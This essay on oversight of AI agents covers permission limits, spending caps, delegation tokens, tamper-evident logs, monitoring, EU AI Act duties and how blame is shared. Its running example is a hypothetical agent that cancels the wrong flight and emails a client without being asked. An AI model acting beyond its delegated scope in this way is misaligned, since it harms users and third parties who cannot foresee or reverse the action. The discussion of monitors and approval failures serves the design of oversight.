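South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, recommend relying mainly on limits to the resources an agent can use, and adding limits to its tasks as a supplement. Ordinary software can enforce "this folder is read-only" because it is clear which files are in the folder, but it can't easily enforce "only rebook my trip" because many different operations might belong to that task. They suggest that the user describe her limits in plain language, have a language model turn them into formal rules, and check the result. In their example, she gives the agent access to one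 project's folders but not to the financial ones. They acknowledge that she may miss a subtle error in the translation, especially if the list of rules is long.

*AI Identity* (2026) describes vaults that store a password and give the agent only a reference to it. A thief who copies the reference gets nothing usable, and the owner can cut off the agent's access by cancelling the reference.

Spending caps show most clearly how a limit can contain unseen harm. Suppose the firm gives an agent its own card with a cap of 200 euros a day, and somebody reviews the statement once a week. If the agent starts wasting money just after a review, and the reviewer notices at the next one, the firm loses at most

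7 × 200 = 1,400 euros.

This holds however badly the agent behaves, as long as the bank enforces the cap. The firm can also choose how much to risk. It could reduce the maximum to 350 euros by lowering the cap to 50 euros, or by keeping the cap at 200 and reviewing the statement four times as often.

The calculation assumes that the reviewer looks when the daily cap resets. If the cap resets at midnight and she looks at noon on Mondays, the agent could spend 200 euros on Monday afternoon, 1,200 from Tuesday to Sunday, and 200 the next Monday morning, for a total of 1,600. The calculation also assumes that she recognises the waste. If she has an even chance of noticing it at each weekly review, the average loss is 2,800 euros and the loss has no fixed maximum.

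In August 2026 the financial technology company Mercury launched a card for companies' AI agents that gives an agent its own payment credential, so it doesn't have to use a person's, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Just Got Their Own Company Credit Cards* (2026).

The cap would have done little to protect the consultant. If the seat to Oslo cost 180 euros, the purchase would have gone through. The more harmful steps required no payment, even though one email can lose a client worth 50,000 euros a year. Limiting the agent to one email a day would not help much either, since that email could be the damaging one. Caps work well for money because a bank can add up the losses.

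It is also hard to limit what an agent can learn by combining information. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) reviewed 89 sources and found no mechanism that limits what an agent may piece together over a whole task. For example, an agent might have permission to read a colleague's diary, a shared mailbox and a staff list. Each reading is allowed, but together they could reveal that the colleague is ill. A system that checks each request separately will not detect this. Surapani and colleagues compared ten families of security mechanism and rated none better than "partial" on this problem.

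Credentials expire at a set time, even if the task changes sooner. For example, an agent may have a credential, valid until Friday, for buying a ticket to a conference in Oslo. If the organisers cancel the conference on Wednesday, the credential still works.

The firm could have prevented the message to the client just by changing the settings on its own mail system so that the agent could save drafts in the work mailbox but not send them. The consultant would then have had to send every message herself, which is a burden if the agent writes 30 a day but not if it writes two.

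### Agent identities and authenticated delegation

A service can place tighter limits on an agent than on its user only if it can tell the two apart. Many services use OAuth, a standard that lets a person give one service access to her account at another, such as letting a calendar app read her itinerary from an airline. *AI Identity* argues that using OAuth unchanged for agents leads them to reuse the user's own token or hold a broad, permanent key.

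South and colleagues propose *authenticated delegation*, which lets a service verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a particular person, and that she has permitted the action. It uses three tokens:

- The *user ID token* says who the user is. An identity provider, a company such as Google that vouches for people's logins, signs it, as it does for ordinary logins today.
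- The *agent-ID token* identifies the agent, which the user has registered with the identity provider. It can also describe the agent's abilities and limitations.
- The *delegation token* says what the agent may do for the user. She signs it herself. It refers to the other two tokens, for example by including a digital fingerprint of each, and should state when it expires or where a service can check whether she has revoked it.

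Suppose the consultant signs a delegation token that covers only her Thursday flight to Oslo and expires at six o'clock. When the agent contacts the airline, the airline checks her signature and verifies the other two tokens with the identity provider. It then checks that the delegation token has not expired, that she has not revoked it, and that it covers the request. A request to cancel the Madrid flight fails the last check, so the airline refuses it.

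If the user changes her mind, she can revoke the agent's token, and the airline will refuse the agent's requests from its next check onwards. If the airline checks only once an hour, the agent could keep acting for almost an hour. Revoking the token also does not recover a seat the agent has already given up.

If the token had been worded loosely, for example as "manage my bookings", the airline would have cancelled the Madrid flight, although its records would have shown that an agent did so on her authority. Surapani and colleagues call this problem the intent gap. A valid signature shows that someone with the user's key delegated authority, but not that the user wanted this particular result. In their example, a user asks for the cheapest flight to Tokyo with a limit of $1,500, and the agent finds one for $847. A payment service can check that $847 is below the limit, but it has no standard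 way to check that the charge follows from "book the cheapest flight". They conclude that more cryptography cannot close the gap.

The scheme also requires the user to trust other companies. The airline has to enforce the limits, and South and colleagues warn that it becomes a critical point of failure. The identity provider could learn which services the agent visits and build a profile of the user. South and colleagues suggest reducing this risk by giving the agent a different pseudonym at each service, or by using credentials that reveal only the facts a service needs.

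### What services support in 2026

Support is most advanced inside companies and in payments. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, now generally available, gives agents their own identities in a company's login system and assigns each a human sponsor. If the sponsor leaves, the system can transfer the agent to someone else. Administrators can set separate rules for agents that act for a user and agents that act alone, and can block any agent that appears risky. The product also works with agents on Amazon's and Google's clouds. But someone has to register each agent first, so it does not help with agents the company does not know about.

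The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI software to tools and data, authenticates the software at each end of a connection. Its specification, which builds on OAuth 2.1 (still a draft in August), lets an agent start with narrow permissions and request more when an operation needs them. Surapani and colleagues note that the token does not identify the person behind the agent. Calls made by Amazon's Bedrock Agents can likewise be traced to a role in the company's system, but not to the person who gave the instruction.

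Tracing authority is harder still when one agent passes work to another. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) finds no ready mechanism in MCP for revoking authority along a chain of agents. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes the permissions that MCP standardises as coarse, and contrasts them with research systems that tie authority to individual operations. According to *AI Identity*, no production-ready standard in April 2026 let every service in such a chain trace authority back to a person.

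Payment companies have moved faster. Mastercard's tokens for agents' purchases carry limits the user has set and show which agent acted. The company reports live transactions in Asia Pacific and elsewhere. Google's Agent Payments Protocol has the user sign a mandate tied to the contents of a transaction and returns a receipt, according to *Provable Authority* (2026). Visa (2026) announced a partnership with OpenAI in June and promises that users will be able to set spending limits and approval thresholds. But Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) reports that the two companies did not know exactly what users would see when they announced the partnership.

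Most of these descriptions come from companies promoting their own products. Even if the products work as described, a card network sees only payments. It could have recorded that an agent bought the consultant's seat to Oslo, but it would have seen the cancellation only if the airline paid a refund, and it would not have seen the email.

### Records that others hold

When the firm has no record of its own, the service's record is usually the best evidence of what happened. The airline has a record of which booking it cancelled, and that record does not depend on the agent's honesty or the condition of the user's laptop. The consultant can download her booking history and share the relevant part, so the firm does not have to approach the airline. However, the record won't show what she asked the agent to do.

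A log on her own device can show this, and it can stay private until something goes wrong. After the client complained, the firm would need to see only the run that produced the email, and could ignore months of private errands. The weakness is that the person who keeps the log may have a reason to alter it. Surapani and colleagues discuss a partial remedy called a hash chain. The computer gives each entry a fingerprint h, which it calculates from the entry and the previous fingerprint:

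h(n) = H(entry n, h(n − 1)).

If someone changes an old entry, its fingerprint and all later ones change too. The owner of the log could recalculate the whole chain, so somebody else needs a copy of a fingerprint. Suppose the consultant's laptop sends the latest one to her firm every evening. The firm can learn practically nothing from it about what she did. But if she later changes an entry made before a fingerprint was sent and gives the firm the altered log, the log's fingerprints won't match the firm's copy. The method can't detect an action that nobody logged.

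The model provider's record may cover the whole exchange between agent and model, if the provider kept it. Chan and colleagues reported in 2024 that some cloud companies let business customers use models without logging, while still filtering for abuse. A firm that chooses this to protect its secrets gives up evidence it may later want. A company that only rents out computing power has less evidence. It knows how much computing power a customer uses, but to learn what an agent did, it would have to inspect the customer's work, which could reveal much else about the customer.

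### Identifiers, monitoring and logs

Chan and colleagues propose three measures that would give outsiders more information about agents. In the table, an agent's "operator" is the company that runs the agent or its model for users.

| Measure | What it reveals | Who must cooperate | Cost to privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent identifier | That an agent is involved and perhaps which one, and for whom it acts | The operator, to attach it, and the service, to read it | Low if it says only "an agent"; higher if it names the user or links her activity across services |
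| Real-time monitoring | Breaches of clear rules and unusual behaviour, while the agent works | The operator or the service | Software examines the activity, but nobody has to store it |
| Activity log | What the agent received and did, for later investigation | The operator or the service, which must keep the records | Highest, because a log can contain private messages, files and information about other people |

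An identifier can be a simple label, or it can point to an "agent card" listing details such as the agent's goals, permissions and tools, and the people responsible for it. If the email had carried a label, the client would have known that software wrote it and might have phoned to check. But the consultant may not want everyone she emails to know that she uses an agent.

Real-time monitoring can stop an action before it does harm. Chan and colleagues compare it to a bank suspending an account when it suspects fraud, and suggest pausing unusually influential actions until the user approves them. Because decisions must be immediate, monitoring works best for clear rules, such as a ban on certain tools. Cancelling a flight breaks no general rule, so a monitor without access to the consultant's diary would have had no reason to stop the cancellation.

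Activity logs can help with mistakes that nobody recognises at the time. To limit the loss of privacy, Chan and colleagues would restrict how much detail each person can see and how many records they can open. A regulator might receive only statistics, while an investigator with a compelling reason could request specific records that identify a user. By the same reasoning, the consultant's firm could let whoever handles the client's complaint open the run that sent the email, but not the consultant's other sessions.

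Deciding how long to keep a log is harder. Some harm takes months to appear, but a log kept for years can become a detailed history of someone's life. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) suggests setting different retention periods for different kinds of action and preserving selected records when a dispute begins. The client's complaint would then protect the record of one email from deletion without extending how long the others are kept.

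The table's column on cooperation doesn't list the employer. An employer that doesn't operate the agent itself can't introduce any of these measures on a private account, and depends on what the operator, the service or the user is willing to share.

### When less supervision remains accountable

Better records can also mislead people about how well they are supervising an agent. Shi and DiFranzo describe a "reduced-supervision paradox". An agent is useful because nobody has to watch each step, but the less people watch, the more they depend on the surrounding system to keep the agent within its authority, stop it when necessary and repair its mistakes. If that system only records what happened, the user may have to prove and correct an error after it has happened.

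They looked for these safeguards in 63 public sources about agents. Of these, 46 were research papers, and most of the rest were technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks.

| Safeguard | Sources that describe it clearly, of 63 |
|---|---|
| Monitoring or a trace of actions | 37 |
| A checkpoint before a consequential action | 6 |
| An independent check of the result | 4 |
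| A way to undo or repair the effects | 2 |
| A way for people to challenge an action | 1 |

The last source was a paper on designing AI that people can contest, and it did not describe a particular agent. Thirty of the sources clearly recognised that agents can affect third parties, but most of these did not explain what an affected person could do about it.

These counts do not show how common the safeguards are in real products, because Shi and DiFranzo chose the sources for their detail, one person coded them, and companies may have controls they do not publish. The counts are better evidence of what agents' builders find worth explaining, and a buyer who relies on public documents will learn much more about how an agent acts than about who can stop it. Another 40 sources described checkpoints partially, often mentioning human review without saying when it took place.

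Shi and DiFranzo's own test is to follow one action through seven stages and check whether the stages remain connected. The table applies this test to the email, using only measures that the consultant's firm could set up on its own systems.

| Stage | What the firm could arrange |
|---|---|
| Permission | The agent may write to clients only about trips the consultant has named |
| Action | The mail system labels the message as the agent's |
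| Trace | The mail system stores the message with the agent's identifier |
| Checkpoint | The mail system holds the message until the consultant releases it |
| Validation | A program compares the message with her work diary, which still shows the workshop |
| Recovery | A colleague telephones the client |
| Contestation | The message says whom to contact if something seems wrong |

With these measures, the firm could answer for the email without seeing her laptop. A harmless message would not need all of them, and Shi and DiFranzo do not want seven approval prompts for every action. But a gap at one stage can make the others useless. For example, if the program finds a conflict with the diary but cannot hold the message, the client will still receive it.

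The firm could arrange hardly any of these stages for the flight cancellation, however, because the airline account belongs to the consultant. She would have to oversee the cancellation herself, with whatever confirmation and refund terms the airline offered. Less supervision can therefore be acceptable for one step of a task but not the next, so a firm should assess each step separately before it approves an agent for "travel".

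Shi and DiFranzo add that the harder an action is to repair, the more evidence and independent review it needs beforehand. This seems right, but it assumes that somebody can provide the review, which is sometimes not possible on a private device.

### Actions that should stay with a person

An organisation should not let an agent act unobserved if one mistake could do more harm than the organisation is willing to accept, no limit would block the harmful cases while allowing the useful ones, and nobody would discover the mistake in time to repair the damage. This rule does not apply to buying a 150-euro train ticket, because the possible loss is small, or to deleting files from a folder with a reliable backup, provided that someone would notice the files were missing before the backup expires.

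An agent that works with a client's confidential files on a private laptop might send one to the wrong person or upload it to an unsuitable website. The user could not get the file back and might never know that it had been sent. A credential that lets the agent read the file gives it the same access whether the use is proper or improper. A firm should therefore keep such files in a workspace that it controls and from which the agent cannot send them elsewhere. If the firm can't do that, it should not give the agent the files.

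Messages with legal effect raise a similar problem. An agent could mistakenly accept a settlement or resign from a post on the user's behalf in a short message, and the recipient may be entitled to rely on it. A spending cap would not apply, and a valid delegation token would make the message look more authoritative.

The people affected by an agent's action may also be unable to find out what happened. Suppose a manager uses an agent on her private account to reject job applicants. A rejected applicant has no reason to suspect an error, because a mistaken rejection looks like any other. The manager sees only the candidates who remain, and the firm sees nothing. The manager should make these decisions herself unless the firm can move them into a system where somebody can review them and applicants can challenge them.

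Surapani and colleagues recommend that high-consequence actions, such as external messages, payments and deletions, require fresh approval from the person whose authority the agent uses. This is a sensible minimum when someone can review the action properly. But users often approve prompts without reading them, so for the cases above it is safer to withhold the ability from the agent and have a person take the final step.

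The agent can still do the preparation. In the rebooking, it could have found the client's address and drafted the apology. The consultant would have had to open the draft to send it, and she would probably have noticed that she was about to withdraw from a workshop she meant to attend.

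## Who is responsible when the overseer cannot see

The consultant's agent had permission to send email as well as draft it, and it told her client that she would miss a workshop she meant to attend. If the client complains, her firm will want to know who was at fault. The consultant is the easiest person to blame, because she gave the instruction and the message went out under her name. But she learned of the message only when the client replied.

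### What blame requires

Accounts of moral responsibility typically set two conditions, which Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, summarise. The person's actions must have helped to cause the outcome, and she must have understood enough about the situation. For agents, this suggests a short argument:

1. A person deserves blame for a harm only if she had influence over it and knew enough to foresee it.
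2. Some users have no influence over an agent's harmful action, or no way to know about it in time.
3. Those users do not deserve blame for that action.

As it stands, the argument excuses too much. A driver who hits a cyclist because he was reading his phone didn't know the cyclist was there, but he should have looked. The requirement has to be that the person knew or should have known, and whether they should have known depends largely on how much effort finding out would have taken.

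Suppose the agent had shown the consultant the prompt "Cancel Tuesday's flight to Madrid?" and she had clicked "yes" without reading it. She could have spotted the error in a second, so she would deserve some blame, though less if this was her fiftieth prompt of the morning. If the prompt had been only "Cancel booking 1?", she would have had to open the airline's website to understand it. In the actual case there was no prompt, and she was in a meeting while the evidence was in a trace and a private mailbox. She can perhaps be faulted for not checking afterwards, but checking then would not have stopped the email.

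The user had some influence, since nothing would have happened without her instruction. Almost everyone else involved, including the airline, also had some influence, so contributing to a harm can't be enough to make someone blameworthy.

A person can also be responsible for repairing harm she is not to blame for. The consultant should call the client no matter who was at fault, because she can best explain what happened. So excusing her from blame need not leave the client without a remedy.

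### The moral crumple zone

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* for the habit of blaming a failure on the nearest human operator, which protects the reputation of the technical system. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Passi and Singh apply the idea to people who use agents, whom they describe as "better positioned to absorb blame than to prevent harm".

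The term "pilot error" often hides the other causes of an accident, according to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a TechDispatch paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. In 2009, ice disrupted the airspeed readings of an Air France plane over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disengaged. The pilots failed to recognise that the plane had stalled, and all 228 people on board died. The pilots made mistakes, but investigators also found that they lacked the training to handle such a situation without automation. An inquiry that blamed only the pilots would have left the next crew just as unprepared.

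One way to spot a moral crumple zone is to ask whether an equally competent person in the same position would probably have failed too. If so, blaming the individual explains very little. In Anthropic's approval experiment, testers let through 86% of the dangerous commands, so replacing one tester with another would rarely have helped. But people can still be at fault for a common failure, as when most drivers on a road break the speed limit. The test is therefore better at showing what needs fixing than at showing that nobody did wrong.

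### Whether choosing to delegate settles the matter

A critic could say that the consultant accepted the risk. Nobody forced her to use an agent, providers admit that agents make mistakes, and she benefited from the time it saved. People who delegate work usually remain responsible for it.

Although she chose to delegate, other people decided what she would be able to see. The provider decided that the agent's final message would mention the new flight but not the cancelled one. Her firm decided that the agent could send from a work mailbox. Even the choice to delegate may belong to someone else, since an employer can require staff to use an agent. Gardhouse and colleagues note that US software companies have sometimes shifted the job of managing risks onto users, and that this can fail when users lack practical control.

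The critic is right about risks a user can foresee and choices she is really offered. If the product had a clearly explained setting that made the agent ask before any cancellation, and the consultant had switched it off, she would bear much of the responsibility for the lost flight. She was also careless to write "my trip" when she had two. But no one offered her a better final message, so she could not have chosen one.

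It would be unfair to blame the provider for every misunderstanding, since it could not have known that Madrid was the wrong city unless the agent had read the user's diary. It seems fairest to hold each party responsible for what it could have seen or changed with reasonable effort.

### Who feels responsible for a crash

Faas and colleagues studied whether people's sense of responsibility depends on how much choice they have. They had 274 people supervise a delivery drone in a simulation. Each participant watched ten 40-second videos of flights. Late in each video, a sound signalled a critical situation, such as bad weather. Ten seconds later, the video stopped and six possible actions appeared. A simulated AI system greyed out the actions it classed as unsafe. Depending on their group, participants could choose from six, four, two or one. They had seven seconds to pick an action or reject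 them all.

In the first nine flights, the correct action was always available. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that all participants experienced at least one crash. They then rated how responsible they, the AI system and its developer were, on a scale from 1 to 7.

Participants with only one available action felt less responsible than those in each of the groups with two, four or six actions, and those three groups did not differ detectably from one another. Participants with one action also felt that they had known less and had less influence on the outcome. Although they felt less responsible themselves, they did not hold the developer detectably more responsible than the other groups did.

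Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove bad options without reducing people's sense of responsibility, as long as a meaningful choice remains. In their experiment, however, removing options this way brought no measurable benefit. Participants made better decisions only when the system left them a single action, which was also when they felt least responsible.

No action could have prevented the crash on the tenth flight, so someone with six options had no more power over it than someone with one. People with a choice may have felt responsible because they were thinking of earlier crashes they could have avoided. But the appearance of a choice may also be enough to make people feel responsible. If so, a prompt with "approve" and "deny" buttons could lead a user to blame herself for a decision she had no means of getting right. Faas and colleagues warn that designers may be tempted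 to offer such pseudo-choices. The option to reject every action was arguably a pseudo-choice, since it could not rescue the drone, and participants used it in fewer than 2% of decisions.

The participants were not experts, and the crashes were not real. The study did not measure how responsible participants considered the organisation that put them in charge of the drone, though that party matters most when an employer supplies the agent. It also measured people's sense of responsibility rather than their actual responsibility.

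### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act puts most of its oversight duties on organisations. Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems and requires providers to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the amended text, the people assigned to oversee such a system must be able to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and monitor it for malfunctions and unexpected behaviour;
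- remain aware of the tendency to rely on its output too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop it so that it halts in a safe state.

The Act requires all of this only "as appropriate and proportionate". It lets the provider build the necessary measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

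Under the Act, a *deployer* is a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority. This differs from a deploying organisation, which makes an agent available to users. A firm that gives its staff an agent is usually both. But when a company sells an agent to consumers, it is the provider under the Act, and the user could be the deployer. Article 2(10), as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), exempts individuals from a deployer's obligations when they use AI for a "purely personal non-professional activity". The provider keeps its own duties.

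The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system, report serious incidents, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk as the Act defines it. Employers must tell affected workers and their representatives before using such a system at work.

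Together, the two articles cover knowledge and the power to intervene fairly well, but they are weaker on attention. Under Article 14, overseers should remain *aware* of their tendency to over-rely on a system, but awareness may not help much. In the coding study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants missed most of the silent defects despite a warning that the tests were limited. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, also finds that the Act, by focusing on providers, does not adequately address design and context as causes of over-reliance.

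### Which agents count as high-risk

Under the EU AI Act, an AI system can be high-risk because it is a product that EU safety law already regulates, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one. It can also be high-risk because its provider intends it for use in one of the eight areas listed in Annex III. These include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review.

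An agent designed only to book travel is in neither group, although a wrong booking may lose its user a client. An agent designed to screen job applicants is high-risk. General-purpose agents, which can do both, are harder to classify. Gardhouse and colleagues describe draft guidelines that the European Commission published in May 2026. Under the draft, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its provider explicitly limits its purpose and excludes high-risk uses in all the relevant documents. A disclaimer in the terms of service would not be enough if the provider's other materials showed that such uses were feasible and foreseeable.

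If a provider excludes these uses, a firm that adapts the agent for hiring may become its provider under the Act and take on a provider's duties. The original provider would normally have to help with documents and technical access, unless it had clearly said that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

These high-risk duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for the areas in Annex III, and from August 2027 to August 2, 2028 for regulated products. Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, except that those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Providers update their agents often, so most agents may not stay exempt for long, but people will probably argue about which updates are significant.

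Providers and deployers of any AI system, including ordinary agents, already have a modest duty to take measures to support the "AI literacy" of staff who operate it for them. The same regulation weakened this duty in July, so organisations no longer have to ensure that anyone reaches a sufficient level.

### Logs that nobody has to keep

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically. Providers must keep these logs under Article 19, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, and deployers must keep them under Article 26. Both must keep the logs for at least six months in most cases, but only "to the extent such logs are under their control".

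This limit is reasonable, because nobody can keep a record they do not have. But neither article requires anyone to obtain control of a log. If an agent writes its log only to an employee's private laptop, the provider and the employer may both correctly say that the log is not under their control.

Responsibility is less clear when a firm could get transcripts from the provider by changing a setting but chooses not to. The firm could claim that it controls no logs. A regulator could answer that the firm controls any record it can get so easily. The regulator's reading seems better, since the firm's would reward firms for choosing not to get the transcripts.

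Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers to monitor a high-risk system on the basis of the provider's instructions for use, even if they cannot see what it does. An employer could therefore be excused from keeping a log it does not have but still have to monitor the actions missing from its records.

### The rebooking under these rules

If the consultant's agent is only a travel tool, none of the high-risk duties will apply to it, even after December 2027. Her firm must still support her AI literacy, but a short course on agents might be enough. For any further protection, the client would have to rely on other law, such as contract and liability law.

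The result could differ if the agent is a general-purpose product whose provider has not properly excluded high-risk uses. On a literal reading, the whole system would then be high-risk, even when it rebooks flights. The table assumes this, and that the only log is on the consultant's laptop.

| Case | Deployer under the Act | Who must arrange oversight | Who must keep the log |
|---|---|---|---|
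| Her firm's agent, used for the work trip | The firm | The firm, which can see only the email | Probably no one |
| Her own agent, used for the work trip | Apparently the consultant | The consultant, who was in a meeting | The consultant |
| Her own agent, used for a holiday | No one with a deployer's duties | No one | No one |

The firm would probably assign oversight of its agent to the consultant, since only she knows which trip she meant. It would have to give her training, authority and support. It would also have to monitor the agent, even though the agent's most harmful step took place in a private airline account.

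If she used her own agent, the exception for personal use would not apply, because the trip was for work. She would apparently have a deployer's obligations, including keeping logs for six months, which few subscribers to a consumer agent will expect. A lawyer might argue that the firm is the deployer, since she was doing its business, but it is hard to say that a firm uses a system "under its authority" if it does not know the system exists.

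If she used the same agent to rebook a holiday, those obligations would no longer apply, although the agent could make the same mistake. The provider would still have to design a high-risk system so that a person can oversee it. That requirement may not apply either if she assembles an agent from open-source software, which the Act mostly exempts unless someone supplies it as a high-risk system.

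The Act offers more protection when a manager uses an agent to reject job applicants. Employment is listed in Annex III, so from December 2027 the deployer will have to tell applicants that it is using such a system. A rejected applicant would then at least have a reason to ask questions. But if the manager secretly uses her private account, her firm will not know there is anything to disclose.

### European and Singaporean guidance

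The European Data Protection Supervisor's paper, published in September 2025, is more specific than the Act about working conditions. It covers automated decisions about people, such as loan or benefit decisions, more than personal errands, and it is not a legal interpretation. It recommends that organisations give overseers fair contracts, enough time for each review, and training that includes examples of the system's failures. It also says overseers must be able to overrule the system without fearing consequences at work.

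TechDispatch cites an experiment in which 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending were no more likely to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones, and tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. An organisation's attitude therefore matters, because an overseer with all the authority she needs may still use it to put her company's interests first.

According to the paper, overseers should have expertise and good intentions, but they should not be solely responsible for effective oversight. The paper recommends looking for the causes of a failure in the system's design before looking for a culprit. The consultant's firm would then ask why the agent could write to a client without anyone knowing, instead of asking why she did not stop it.

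Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, first published in January 2026, is voluntary and written specifically for agents. It recommends that organisations assess and limit risks in advance, make people meaningfully accountable, put technical controls in place, and enable users to act responsibly, mainly through information and training. This gives users a more explicit role than the European paper does, which makes sense for agents because the user often knows best what she wanted. But the consultant could not have learned from training what her agent was doing during her meeting. A user can fairly take responsibility for the settings she controls and the warnings she receives, but not for actions the product never shows her.

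### Sharing the burden

Passi and Singh would divide responsibility between the companies that build agents and the organisations that deploy them. They ask builders to let users click on part of a result to see the steps behind it, and to explain what each control does and when to use it. A user who clicked on "rebooked to Oslo on Friday" could then find the cancelled Madrid flight without searching through the agent's whole trace.

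Passi and Singh address control over logs more directly in their advice to deploying organisations. Before adopting an agent, an organisation should insist on access to records of incidents, the right to an independent assessment, and clear rules on how long the provider keeps data. It should define in advance what counts as an incident, and say who may halt the agent, revoke its credentials or demand an inspection of its trace. They write that the ability to audit an agent should not depend on "vendor goodwill".

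This would help a large company, which can refuse to buy. It would help a ten-person firm much less, because it will probably have to accept the provider's standard terms. Anthropic's plan for smaller teams, for example, does not include the Compliance API. A consumer can't negotiate at all, and no contract covers an agent the employer doesn't know about. In these cases, the same rights would have to come from legislation or the provider's default settings.

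Mateescu's 2026 workshop paper, *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI*, starts from the relationship between the user and the agent. It proposes five conditions for legitimate delegation, each with a question for assessing it. The last column applies the conditions to the rebooking.

| Condition | Question | The rebooking |
|---|---|---|
| Authorization | Can the user decide which activities to delegate, and change her mind? | Only partly: she gave access to her mailbox, but never chose to delegate messages to clients |
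| Bounded scope | Does the agent's authority have clear limits? | No: it could cancel any booking and write to anyone |
| Intelligible oversight | Can she reconstruct what it did and why? | Yes, from the trace, but only afterwards |
| Contestability | Can she interrupt, revise or reverse its actions? | She could have closed her laptop, but she can't take back the email |
| Preserved human capacities | Does she still have opportunities to supervise, understand and judge? | A single task can't show this |

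The conditions on authorization and scope are the most useful here because they identify problems that existed before the agent acted. Mateescu warns of authority that comes from default settings or broad consent without meaningful control by the user. For example, a user might grant "access to your mailbox" without being told that this includes permission to write to clients.

The condition on human capacities has weaker support. Mateescu cites a survey of 666 people in which frequent users of AI tools showed less critical thinking, but he acknowledges that the survey did not study agents. It also found only an association, so people who think less critically may use AI more. He suggests active confirmations as one sign that an agent preserves users' judgment, but experiments with permission prompts suggest that too many confirmations can have the opposite effect.

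The conditions also leave out the client, who may be harmed without having delegated anything. They cover only whether the *user* can contest an action. They help determine whether a delegation is legitimate but do not establish who should answer for an illegitimate one.

One way to fill that gap is to assign each failure to whoever could most easily have prevented it. The provider could have separated permission to read email from permission to send it, and listed the cancelled flight in the agent's final message. The firm could have limited the agent to drafts in the work mailbox. The consultant could have written "move Thursday's flight to Oslo". All three therefore share responsibility, the consultant mostly for the flight. The client could not have prevented the mistake, so it should not have to work out which of the three to complain to. The firm is the obvious place to start, since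 the message came from its mailbox, and it can settle the rest with the provider and the consultant.
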